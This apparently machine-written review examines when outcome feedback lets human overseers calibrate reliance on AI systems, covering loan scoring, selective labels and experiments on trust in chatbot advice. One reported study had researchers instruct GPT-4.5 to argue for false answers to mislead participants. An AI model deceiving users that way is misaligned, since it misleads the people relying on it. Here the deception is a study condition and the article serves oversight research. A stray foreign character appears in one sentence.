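# The limits of outcome feedback in overseeing AI: missing outcomes and changing systems

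## What is outcome feedback, and when can it be trusted?

Outcome feedback is information about what happened in a case, once it reaches the person or body that judges or corrects an AI system. Psychologists often use the term more narrowly. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the correct response that an experimenter shows a participant after each case. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the correct response in advance, and often nobody learns it afterwards.

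People who see how an AI system's outputs turned out can, in principle, learn when to follow the system and when to overrule it. But in many settings where AI now gives advice or makes decisions, they see only some of the results, see them years late, or see results that the advice itself changed.

### The parts of a case

For example, an applicant asks a bank to lend them 10,000 euros over three years. An AI system makes a prediction that the applicant has an 8% chance of defaulting. A loan officer then makes the decision to approve or refuse the loan. The same prediction could lead to either decision, depending on how much risk the bank accepts. The outcome is whether the borrower repays over the three years. The label is the bank's record of that outcome, such as "default" for anyone who falls 90 days behind. The label usually matches the outcome, but a borrower who falls 90 days behind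 and then repays everything will have a label that is wrong for some purposes.

The overseer is whoever must notice the system's errors and act on them. Here the overseers are the officer and, behind her, the bank's risk department. The officer gets outcome feedback if somebody tells her, three years later, how the loan went.

She can learn almost nothing from one loan. A default doesn't show that the 8% score was wrong, because about 8% of such borrowers should default if the score is right. She needs a track record, which is the set of past outcomes an overseer uses to infer how good a system is. Of 100 loans scored at 8%, about 8 should default, but if the loans default independently of one another, the count will commonly fall anywhere between 3 and 13 by chance. So 100 loans are too few for her to tell a true risk of 8% from a true risk of 11%.

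A stated accuracy figure is a poor replacement for such a record. If the vendor advertises 90% accuracy, somebody has counted outcomes, but in other cases, perhaps at another bank in another year. The officer also cannot tell from the figure which kinds of applicant the system gets wrong. The figure may not even indicate skill, because where one borrower in ten defaults, a system that predicts repayment for everybody is also 90% correct.

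A process check judges how an output was produced, or whether it is consistent, without waiting for the outcome. The officer might find that the system treated a monthly income as an annual one, or that the score changes when she enters the same application twice. The main advantage is that she can find this out the same afternoon, but an output can pass every such check and still be a bad forecast.

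Decision theorists have long argued for judging decisions by their process, because outcomes also depend on things that nobody controls. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on judgement and choice, see merit in this argument but think that people cannot ignore outcomes. People have learned from results all their lives, and results are visible and often unambiguous, whereas evaluating a process is complicated and requires a correct picture of the task. The loan officer will find it hard to form that picture if she does not know how the system weighs an application, because she then has little process to inspect.

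### Who learns from outcomes

The officer uses outcomes to set her reliance, which is how far she follows the system's output, regardless of how much she says she trusts it. She wants her reliance to be calibrated, which means following the system more in the kinds of cases where it is right more often. To do that, she needs the outcome of each case while she still remembers the details. An overall default rate will not show her that the scores are inaccurate for, say, the self-employed.

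The bank needs default rates by score, month and branch, so that its risk department can detect a slow decline that no single officer would notice. The developer needs labels in bulk, because the next version of the system trains on them. A wrong label does more damage in training than when an officer uses it. If the records systematically count late payers as defaulters, the next version will predict late payment, but people will still read its output as a prediction of default.

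*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division. It describes human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and it separates three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in the AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer watches for drift (a decline in performance over time) across many cases and eventually retrains the system. In compliance oversight, a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. These layers do not correspond exactly to the loan officer, bank and developer, but like the radiologist, the loan officer has to intervene before harm occurs, and so before there is an outcome to learn from. Outcome feedback therefore can't help her with the loan on her desk, only with later loans that resemble the earlier ones.

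*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a talk that says effective overseers need enough control over the system, suitable intentions, and "epistemic access", which means being in a position to know the relevant facts. Outcome feedback is one way of getting that access, and European law presupposes that overseers have some way. Under the EU AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must reach its users in a form that enables its overseers to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This duty will cover credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. A loan officer who never learns which loans failed can spot a crashed system or an absurd score, but she can hardly spot a system whose scores are plausible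 but consistently wrong.

### How experience produces unwarranted confidence

Long experience may not be enough for an overseer to work this out. By 1978, research had documented poor judgement in experts and laypeople alike, even though they had great confidence in their judgement. In a *Psychological Review* article that year, Einhorn and Hogarth asked why experience had not corrected them.

Whether outcome feedback can be trusted depends largely on the structure of the task. Acting on a judgement usually determines which outcomes anyone sees. An employer who trusts her own judgement of talent, for example, never finds out how the applicants she rejected would have done. The outcomes she does see depend on her judgement, but also on the base rate (how common success is among all applicants), the selection ratio (the share of applicants she accepts), and any effect of being accepted.

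A loan officer can have a high success rate even if her decisions add nothing. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 800 of them would repay. The officer approves 500 by tossing a coin. About 400 of the 500 repay, so her success rate is 80%, the same as if she had approved everyone. Now suppose the bank telephones every borrower before each payment is due, and the calls prevent half of the defaults. About 450 of the 500 then repay, and her success rate rises to 90% even though she still chooses by coin toss.

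A colleague with real skill, whose bank makes no such calls, might pick out 450 good borrowers among his 500. He also sees 90%. On paper the two officers look the same, because the calls have made up for the extra bad loans that the coin let through. The difference would still show among the people they turned down, if anybody could see how those loans would have gone. Of the coin-tosser's 500 refusals, 400 would have repaid, or 80%, exactly the rate among those she approved before the telephone calls did their work. Of the skilled officer's refusals, 350 would have repaid, or 70%. In symbols, skill is the gap

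P(would repay | approved) − P(would repay | refused),

where both terms leave out the effect of the calls. It is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for the coin and 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 for the colleague. The bank's records contain no trace of the second term, and the telephone calls distort the first.

Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that generated outcomes by combining such task variables with judgements of varying quality. They report that people can become and stay overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. People fail to correct for this partly because turning a count of successes into a probability means also considering the cases where the event did not occur. People tend to neglect those cases, much as they tend not to look for evidence against their own hypotheses. Einhorn called tasks of this kind "outcome-irrelevant learning structures", in which a run of good results may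 be irrelevant to correcting poor judgement, or even harmful, when the person misunderstands how the results come about.

The same arithmetic applies when the judgement comes from an AI. If an officer follows a worthless AI score instead of the coin, she will still see four loans in five succeed, and she may well conclude that the score works.

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer had a more basic worry about learning from experience, which Einhorn and Hogarth also summarise. In a laboratory or classroom, learners know that there is something to learn. In ordinary life, people may not know this, or may not know what they should be learning, and it is often unclear afterwards whether they have learned it. A loan officer using a risk score faces the same problems. She may not have been told that the score has weak spots. If she suspects one, it could lie in the type of applicant, the size of the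 loan or the state of the economy. If her results improve next year, she may not be able to tell whether she has learned something or the economy has improved.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Robin Hogarth later gave this line of thought its best-known terms, "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) traces them to a book he published in 2001 and to a story told by the medical author Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for recognising typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt his patients' tongues with his hands, one after another. The patients he picked out did go on to develop typhoid, because he was infecting them as he examined them.

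A learning environment is kind when feedback is accurate, plentiful and directly links outcomes to the judgements behind them, and wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The physician's case is an extreme example of a wicked environment, because his method caused his success and each new patient made him more confident.

The 2015 paper makes the distinction more exact by separating two settings: the one in which a person learns, and the one in which that person applies the lesson. A kind environment is one where the two match, apart from random error. To show the ways in which they can fail to match, Hogarth and colleagues follow a personnel manager who chooses candidates by a test score:

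- She hires only people above a cut-off, so she never observes how low scorers would have performed.
- The people she hires get excellent mentors, which raises their performance whatever the test was worth.
- The local university lowers its admission standards, the best candidates stop applying, and she does not realise it.
- She goes by physical appearance, which has no relation to performance at all.

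Random noise does not make an environment wicked on this account, even though a kind environment with a lot of noise may allow worse predictions than a mildly wicked one. The distinction is practical because more data reduces random error but may not reduce a systematic mismatch. If the personnel manager hires another thousand people above the cut-off, she will learn much more about high scorers but nothing more about low scorers.

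People tend to assume that the two settings match, partly because it is easy and partly because even someone who knows that observations are missing has no obvious rule for correcting the estimate. Early bad luck can also make a mistaken view last. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which a person drops an option after a bad result and so never collects the evidence that might have changed their mind. For example, a loan officer who stops consulting the score after two embarrassing defaults doesn't find out how it would have done later, so her distrust may be as badly founded as her colleague's trust.

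They consider a kind environment necessary for accurate intuition, but not sufficient. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023), in *Mental Models and Learning*, ran a laboratory experiment on base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is, and found that participants kept making poor decisions despite receiving informative feedback. How people handle feedback on AI advice is not well studied. Of the 74 experiments on human–AI decisions that Berger and colleagues re-examined, only 10 gave participants any outcome feedback.

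### Five conditions for trusting past outcomes

These ideas give five conditions under which an overseer can trust an AI system's past outcomes as a guide to how much to rely on the system.

1. The overseer sees outcomes for the cases that matter, including the ones that the decision turned away.
2. The decision did not alter the outcomes.
3. The outcomes come soon enough, and often enough, to learn from.
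4. The recorded result measures the thing that people actually care about.
5. The system, the data and the task are still the ones that produced the track record.

This list organizes a scattered literature and doesn't come from any single source. The conditions on missing cases and altered outcomes come from the example of the personnel manager's cut-off and her mentors. Berger and colleagues support the timing condition by listing noise and delay among the obstacles to learning. The need for the right measure follows from the gap between an outcome and its label. The need for sameness extends the example of the changed applicant pool. AI makes this need much more pressing because a human adviser changes slowly, while a developer can replace a model overnight without changing its name or interface.

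When outcomes are late or rare, the overseer mostly just lacks information, and she has a fair chance of knowing it. When the other conditions fail, she is more likely to be misled, because she keeps receiving results that look like evidence, as the typhoid doctor did.

The table applies the list to ten uses of AI. The delays are rough orders of magnitude. Which condition each use fails first is a matter of judgement, and most fail more than one.

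| Application | Outcome | Usual delay | Condition that fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | The borrower repays or defaults | Months to years | Seeing the cases that matter: refused applicants have no loan to repay |
| Bail | The defendant returns to court without a new arrest | Weeks to a year or more | Seeing the cases that matter: a detained defendant cannot miss a hearing |
| Hiring | The new employee does the job well | Months to years | Seeing the cases that matter: rejected candidates work elsewhere or not at all |
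| Sepsis alerts (warnings of a life-threatening reaction to infection) | The patient develops sepsis or does not | Hours to days | Unaltered outcomes: treatment after an alert may prevent what the alert predicted |
| Cancer screening | The patient has cancer or does not | Days to weeks after a biopsy, years after an all-clear | Soon and often enough: a missed tumour may surface only years later |
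| Driving | The journey ends with or without a crash | Seconds to hours | Soon and often enough: serious crashes are rare per mile |
| Essay marking | The mark reflects the quality of the essay | Days, for a second marker's opinion | The right measure: another marker's opinion stands in for quality |
| Content moderation | The post did or did not break the rules | Days to weeks, if somebody appeals | The right measure: a reviewer's reading of the rules stands in for the answer |
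| Personal advice | The person's life goes better or worse for it | Months to years, and few people report back | The right measure: the user's approval on the day stands in for the result |
| Coding | The program works and stays easy to maintain | Minutes for tests, months for hidden faults | The same system: a new model may be in use before the old one's faults appear |

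## Do people judge AI advice well with outcome feedback, and without it?

Even an overseer who sees every outcome promptly and accurately may rely on the AI badly, because she also has to draw the right lesson from the outcomes and act on it. To find out whether people do this, researchers can give two groups the same advice and show the right answers to only one of them. Few have done so. Another survey, which Berger and colleagues cite, found that only 6 of 124 studies offered any outcome feedback. The existing experiments suggest that people adjust their reliance when they see outcomes, but by less than they should. Without outcomes, they mostly keep trusting the AI or rely on weaker clues.

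### Five conversations with an advisor

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn over repeated conversations how far to trust a chatbot. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated how confident they were. One question asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and the students got 49% right, which is no better than guessing.

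Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", in chats of up to five minutes, and answered each question again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers had told it to argue for whichever answer they assigned and to make false statements if that helped.

The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. A helpful advisor argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two, and an unhelpful one in none. Every advisor agreed with the student's first answer twice and disagreed twice, so the advisors differed in accuracy but not in how often they agreed with the student. After each conversation, the student saw the correct answer. The fifth conversation was the test, on a question the student had been very unsure about, and the advisor always argued against the student's answer.

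The helpful advisor persuaded 95% of students in this final conversation, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. On this measure, the difference between the helpful and unhelpful advisors was statistically significant, but the mixed advisor did not differ significantly from either.

The 61% needs a baseline, because students who are unsure of an answer will sometimes change it for no particular reason. Jones and colleagues set the chance of such a switch at

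(1 − c) / 2,

where c is the student's confidence in the first answer, from 0 to 1. Somebody who is certain never switches by chance, and somebody who is completely unsure switches half the time. Average confidence on the final question was 21%, so about 40% of students should have switched anyway. The unhelpful advisor therefore still had a real influence, even though it had been wrong four times out of four and the students had seen the correct answer every time.

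A second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 other students but never showed them the correct answers. The helpful advisor now persuaded 90% of students, the mixed one 88% and the unhelpful one 89%, so the advisor's track record made no difference. Students' reliance on the advisors also did not change systematically over the first four conversations, as it had with feedback. In the first experiment, when the unhelpful advisor disagreed with a student, its rate of persuasion had fallen from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth.

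The students who saw no answers trusted every advisor about as much as the other students trusted the helpful one. Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in chatbots starts high and falls when people see failures, though they had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the advisor proved helpful. If their conclusion is right, people who see no outcomes will keep relying on an AI system at the high level they began with.

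Feedback also had a drawback for students with the helpful advisor. They had seen its good record, and when it argued for a false answer to the final question, 96% of them accepted it. Across all three groups, accuracy on that question fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it.

The students with feedback also learned that the unhelpful advisor was usually wrong, but not why. After the experiment, they rated two explanations on a seven-point scale of likelihood. On average, they gave 5.7 to the advisor having made honest errors and 5.9 to somebody having instructed it to mislead them. An overseer would want to respond very differently to these two possibilities, but would get little help from a list of wrong answers in distinguishing them.

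### A randomised replication, and its limits

The two experiments ran at different times, so their students may have differed in motivation or in attitudes to AI. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment with 420 students and randomly chose who would see the correct answers. They left out the mixed advisor and made the final test much harder. It used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The percentages from this experiment can be compared with one another but not with the earlier ones.

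With feedback, the helpful advisor talked 67% of students out of their correct answer, and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the helpful advisor did so with 38% and the unhelpful one with 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

About half of the 420 students saw only a one-line message with the advisor's answer instead of having a conversation. They followed the answer much less often than the students who had a conversation, but the effect of feedback looked similar in both groups.

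| Final question | Form of advice | Correct answers shown | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | Conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student was confident and right | Conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Student was confident and right | Conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Student was confident and right | One-line message | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
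| Student was confident and right | One-line message | No | 19% | – | 16% |

On the main measure, students who could talk to the advisor were not significantly better at telling a good advisor from a bad one, even though they could ask questions and notice contradictions. Conversation did make the advice more persuasive, and a good record made it more persuasive still.

These results come from students at one American university, who answered quiz questions in a single session and received no reward for correct answers. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5. The advisor was also unusual because it was following instructions to argue for false answers. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may reveal it by hedging or contradicting itself, or it may sound just as sure.

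A fourth experiment removes some of these doubts. It recruited adults online, with an average age of 37, and 140 of them took advice from the newer GPT-5. All of them saw the correct answers. In the final conversation, the helpful version persuaded 90% of participants and the mixed version 55%, so people还 still learned from feedback when the model was different and the group was broader. Other participants took advice from a human, and the advisor's record made little difference (helpful advisors persuaded 51% and mixed ones 45%). Jones and colleagues suspect that the human advisors often explained even correct answers badly and so got less credit for them.

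But the fourth experiment had no group without feedback, so the evidence that people fail to judge a chatbot when they see no outcomes still rests on students and GPT-4.5. The evidence that they succeed when they see outcomes comes from feedback that was instant and indisputable. The effects of bad financial advice, by contrast, may take years to appear and are then easy to blame on something else.

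### Feedback and explanations

Developers often try to help users judge an AI system by explaining its outputs. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021), a preprint later published as a paper at the 2024 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, directly compared explanations with outcome feedback. In two online experiments, 1,511 participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. Ten couples counted towards the results.

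Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned participants to six groups. Two groups got no explanation, two saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI system's estimates overall, and two saw a chart of the factors behind its estimate for the couple in question. In each pair, one group learned after every couple whether there had been a second date, and the other did not.

The measure of reliance was the weight of advice:

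weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI estimate).

If a participant starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 60%, the weight is (40 − 60) / (40 − 80) = 0.5. The weight is 1 for someone who adopts the AI's estimate and 0 for someone who ignores it. A negative weight means the person moved away from the AI's estimate. The researchers left out cases where the first estimate was already within 15 percentage points of the AI's, because the slider moved in steps of five and small revisions were awkward.

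Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice in both experiments. Explanations had a smaller and less reliable effect. The overall chart significantly increased the weight of advice only in the first experiment, and the chart for the individual couple didn't significantly increase it in either. The effect of explanations also depended on where the researchers drew the 15-point line.

A likely reason is that the AI system was more accurate than the participants on average, and participants could see this from the outcomes. A chart may show that the system gives a lot of weight to how attractive two people found each other, but not whether attraction predicts second dates. Ahn and colleagues also point to earlier research in which people judged other humans by their intentions but machines by their results. They tested only one design for each type of explanation, so a better chart might have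 had a larger effect.

Accuracy improved much less than reliance. Seeing the AI estimates reduced participants' average error by 14.6% with neither feedback nor explanations, and by 18.5% with feedback alone. The extra benefit of feedback was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second.

The detailed results suggest that this is because feedback made participants rely more on the AI without making them much better at choosing when to rely on it. Without feedback or explanations, 57% of estimates improved after the participant saw the AI's, and 21% got worse. With feedback, the proportions were similar, at 57% and 23%, but the changes were larger. The average reduction in error grew from 31% to 43% for estimates that improved, and the average increase grew from 62% to 72% for those that got worse. Ten couples may be too few for participants to learn which kinds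 of couple the system gets wrong.

Participants with feedback did react to individual failures. In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues found that these participants generally relied on the AI more from one couple to the next. But when they had followed the AI and it turned out to be further off than their own first estimate, they relied on it less for the next couple, and their error went up. Participants without feedback showed no such reaction, because they couldn't know that the advice had made their estimates worse.

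One failure is a poor reason to withdraw from a system that is better on average. The reaction resembles the hot-stove effect, although these participants kept seeing the AI estimates and so had a chance to regain trust in them.

### Do feedback and explanations work better together?

An explanation might be more useful to people who also see outcomes, because they can check whether the cases with convincing explanations are the ones that turn out right. Berger and colleagues found a pattern like this in their 74 studies, which come from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. That meta-analysis found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

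Synergy is the difference between how well a human and an AI perform together and how well the better of the two performs alone. Measuring it in standard deviations allows comparison across tasks as different as screening luggage and predicting basketball results. Of 370 such measurements, 98 came from conditions with outcome feedback. Synergy was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, but the evidence for a real difference was tentative.

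The effect of feedback was much clearer among studies that gave explanations. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31, and the 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right) ran from −0.48 to −0.11. With both explanations and feedback, synergy was 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues take this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can learn to verify the AI's reliability. Without outcome feedback, a plausible explanation may do little more than make the system look competent.

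But this comparison is between studies, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who chose to give feedback may also have chosen different tasks, participants or AI systems. If they tended to pick tasks in which humans and AI are good at different things, synergy would be higher in those studies even if nobody learned from the feedback. Berger and colleagues checked the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the results held each time, but they could not check characteristics that nobody recorded. The result for feedback combined with explanations also rests on only 24 measurements from four studies.

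The speed-dating experiments are better evidence about cause and effect, because Ahn and colleagues assigned both feedback and explanations at random. They found no sign that the two work better together for either reliance or accuracy. The experiments used a single task and did not measure synergy, so the idea remains a promising hypothesis that may still hold elsewhere.

The re-analysis may also underestimate how much feedback helps, because most of the studies reported only average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, before anyone could have learned anything. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants came to side with a better-performing AI over time when the task gave them informative signals, but not when it gave them none.

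### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

People who see no outcomes still form a view of how good an AI system is. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, suspected that when a system agrees with people on questions they feel sure about, they conclude that it is accurate and follow it on questions they feel unsure about.

Their first experiment separated agreement from accuracy with a neat piece of arithmetic. The task was again speed dating, this time with a yes-or-no prediction of whether one person wanted to see the other again. From a pilot study, the researchers selected 20 cases in which most people gave the same answer and felt confident about it. The majority was right in 14 of these and wrong in 6. The researchers then set up three versions of an AI model:

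- One gave the majority's answer in all 20 cases, and so was right in 14.
- One departed from the majority in 3 of the cases where most people were right and 3 where they were wrong. It agreed with them in 14 cases and was right in 11 + 3 = 14.
- One departed from the majority in 6 cases of each kind. It agreed with them in only 8 cases and was right in 8 + 6 = 14.

All three were 70% accurate, so how often a model agreed with people carried no information about how good it was.

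Each of the 301 participants saw one of three models and never learned any outcomes. They then worked through ten cases that people tend to be unsure about, in which all three models gave identical advice. Participants who had seen the most agreeable model changed their answers to match its advice significantly more often than those who had seen the least agreeable one. They also followed its advice more often when it was wrong, and thought the model more accurate, competent and reliable.

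In a second experiment, with 466 participants, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. Participants now relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect. So one summary figure, without the outcome of every case, may be enough for people to stop using agreement as a guide. But this figure described cases that people found easy to judge, and they applied it to cases they found hard.

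A third experiment tried to keep the amount of agreement constant while varying how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Participants again saw no outcomes. A confident disagreement reduced their reliance on the model if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt sure about, but made no difference if they had mostly agreed on cases they felt unsure about. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when the model contradicts something they do know. This result is less secure than the other two because the amount of agreement came out uneven, and the researchers had to restrict the analysis to 308 of the 402 participants.

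### When agreement misleads

Agreement can be a reasonable guide. Let h be the share of a person's confident answers that are right, and a the AI system's accuracy on the same yes-or-no questions. If the two make their mistakes independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a).

A loan officer who is right 80% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate system in 68% of cases and with a 94% accurate system in about 76%. Given enough cases, she can tell the systems apart because she agrees more often with the better one.

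This fails when the person and the system make the same error. Suppose the officer feels sure about 100 applicants. She judges the 80 with salaried jobs correctly. She expects the other 20, who are self-employed, to default, but all of them would repay. System A learned the same prejudice from the bank's past decisions. System B makes a few mistakes in both groups.

| | Right on 80 salaried applicants | Right on 20 self-employed applicants | Accuracy | Agreement with the officer |
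|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 80 | 0 | 80% | – |
| System A | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| System B | 76 | 18 | 94% | 78% |

System B agrees with her on the 76 salaried applicants they both judge correctly and the 2 self-employed applicants they both judge wrongly. If she went by agreement, she would prefer System A by a wide margin. System A will never correct her, and each time it repeats her mistake about a self-employed applicant, she will feel more certain that both of them are right. If she had the outcomes, she would rank System B above System A.

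Agreement is also a weak guide when people's confidence is misplaced. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If a person is right 55% of the time (h = 0.55), a perfect AI system would agree with them 55% of the time and a coin toss would agree 50% of the time, a difference that would take hundreds of cases to notice. The questions were unusually tricky, so most people's confident answers in their own line of work should be more accurate, but no one can tell how much more without some outcomes.

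### Earlier evidence that people can manage without feedback

Jones and colleagues discuss two older findings that conflict with the results with GPT-4.5. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) both found that people could adapt to the quality of an advisor without explicit feedback.

In Yaniv and Kleinberger's study, people estimated the years of historical events and received advice in the form of a best guess and a range. Such advice contains clues to its quality. A range of nine centuries suggests that the advisor doesn't know the answer. An advisor who dates the signing of the American constitution to 1450 is plainly ignorant, while one who says 1778 is close enough to jog a person's own memory. When a question has only two possible answers, a bad advisor's choice looks as reasonable as a good one's. A chatbot can also surround an implausible answer with a fluent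 explanation, which may hide how implausible the answer is.

Pescetelli and Yeung found that people trusted advisors who confidently agreed with them. That trust is well placed as long as the answers the person and the advisor share are mostly right. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed agreement as a clue. In their first two experiments, each student had been right about two of the first four questions and wrong about the other two. The helpful advisor agreed with the two right answers and the unhelpful one with the two wrong answers, so both agreed with the student twice. In the formula above, h is one half, so agreement is also one half, however accurate the AI is.

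That keeps the experiment clean, but the situation is unusual. On most everyday matters, people's confident beliefs are right more than half the time, so a chatbot's agreement with them is some evidence that it is right. The finding that people can't judge a chatbot without feedback may therefore be too pessimistic for subjects they know well. It is probably more accurate for the questions people most often bring to a chatbot, which are the ones they can't answer themselves.

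Even without feedback, students could partly tell false advice from true. In the first four conversations of the randomised experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 48% of the time if it was false. Yet in the final conversation, students who had just resisted several false answers relied on the same advisor as much as other students did. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

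### Failing to learn and failing to act

The students may have learned nothing about the advisor, or they may have learned that it was poor and followed it anyway. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) offers a way to separate these possibilities. It re-analyses an experiment in which 240 people worked with AI answers on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten cases for each task. For every case, participants decided whether to use the AI answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

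In 67.3% of cases, the stated belief did not change at all, even though feedback came every time. Some of this may be sensible. The researchers compared people with an ideal learner, whose belief after c correct and f incorrect AI answers is

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f),

where p is the belief at the start and S is how many past cases that belief is worth. Take someone who starts at 70% and gives this belief the weight of ten cases. After one correct answer, the ideal belief is 8/11, or about 73%. After one incorrect answer, it is 7/11, or about 64%. A person who thinks in steps of ten would leave the slider at 70 after the correct answer and would be doing nothing wrong. So an unchanged report doesn't prove that the person learned nothing.

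Over all cases, reported beliefs moved about half as far as those of the ideal learner, but this average describes individual reports poorly. Most reports did not change, and those that did moved 95% as far as the ideal learner's beliefs. Biswas and colleagues caution that the 95% figure describes a selected set of cases and does not show that people are nearly ideal learners.

Rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some participants never changed their stated belief in any of the 30 cases, even though the feedback they saw was, on average, as surprising as everyone else's. At the start of a task, their beliefs were about 30 points away from the AI system's real accuracy, no further off than other people's. By the end, the other participants had narrowed the gap to 21 points, while these participants had not narrowed theirs.

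Biswas and colleagues distinguish three ways in which feedback can fail: people don't change their belief about the AI, they change it too little, or they change it but rely on the AI as much as before. Someone whose belief doesn't change might need a running total of the AI's successes and failures, while someone who already knows that the AI is poor at a task needs help using that knowledge to decide whether to rely on it. Their data mostly concern beliefs. They recorded when people used the AI's answer but did not model how changes in belief affected that choice, so they can't say how common the third failure is.

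The exit ratings from the chatbot experiments give some hints that people's opinions of an advisor don't always match how much they follow it. The students who saw the unhelpful advisor fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed its advice. In the second experiment, students without feedback said that the helpful advisor had been wrong less often than the unhelpful one, yet they followed both equally. This second hint is weak, because students without feedback in the randomised experiment noticed no such difference in how often the advisors were wrong. Jones and colleagues also point out that people may base such ratings partly on how often they remember following the advice.

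Even so, people can evidently have a low opinion of an adviser and still follow its advice, particularly when they have little confidence in their own answer. A bank that wants to know whether its loan officers have learned from past defaults would learn more from looking at which applications they approve than from asking how much they trust the score.

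## Why do decisions hide the outcomes that would test them?

In lending, hiring and bail, the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels, because the records contain them only if the bank makes the loan, the employer hires the applicant or the judge releases the defendant.

Selective labels make both AI systems and people hard to test. To find out whether an algorithm would make better bail decisions than judges, a researcher has to try it on past cases, which have outcomes only where a judge chose release. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) identifies the core problem as evaluation data that come from the same decision system people hope to improve.

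Overseers also see only one kind of mistake. A loan officer sees which of her approved loans go bad but never learns which of the applicants she refused would have repaid, so every mistake she learns about is a reason to be stricter. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) describes a lender whose applicants all look alike. Each loan earns 1 − c if the borrower repays and loses c if not, so lending breaks even when the repayment rate is c. A refusal counts as zero because nobody can know what the loan would have earned.

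If the break-even rate is 80% and a new group of applicants would repay 85% of the time, there is about an 18% chance that seven or fewer of the first ten borrowers repay. If the lender then stops lending to the group, the mistake becomes permanent, which is the "hot stove" effect. Wei shows that a lender who values early profits over later ones should be more lenient at the start, when each loan also provides information, and raise its approval threshold towards c as outcomes accumulate. Even a lender who follows this optimal policy can have an unlucky run and stop lending to the group for good.

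### What 600 loans reveal about 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The officer approves 600 of them, and 30 default, which is a default rate of 5%. The bank wants to know what the rate would have been if she had approved everyone. It is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × r = 3% + 0.4 × r,

where r is the default rate that the 400 refused applicants would have had. If all 400 would have repaid, the overall rate is 3%. If all 400 would have defaulted, it is 43%. Every value in between fits the bank's records equally well.

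The officer probably refused the riskier applicants, which would put r above 5%. But this assumes she has some skill at telling applicants apart, which is one of the things the bank wanted to find out. If she had decided by tossing a coin, r would be about 5%.

A bigger sample doesn't help either. With 100,000 applicants and the same proportions, the range is still 3% to 43%, because its width equals the share of applicants refused. The range would be 5 percentage points wide for a bank that refuses one applicant in twenty, and 90 points wide for a bank that refuses nine in ten.

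### What a model learns from approved cases

An AI model trained on these records has the same gap. Let Y be the outcome, X the details on record, and D the decision, with D = 1 for the decision that reveals the outcome. The bank wants P(Y | X), the chance of default for anyone with details X. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that the model instead learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of default for people with details X whom someone chose to approve.

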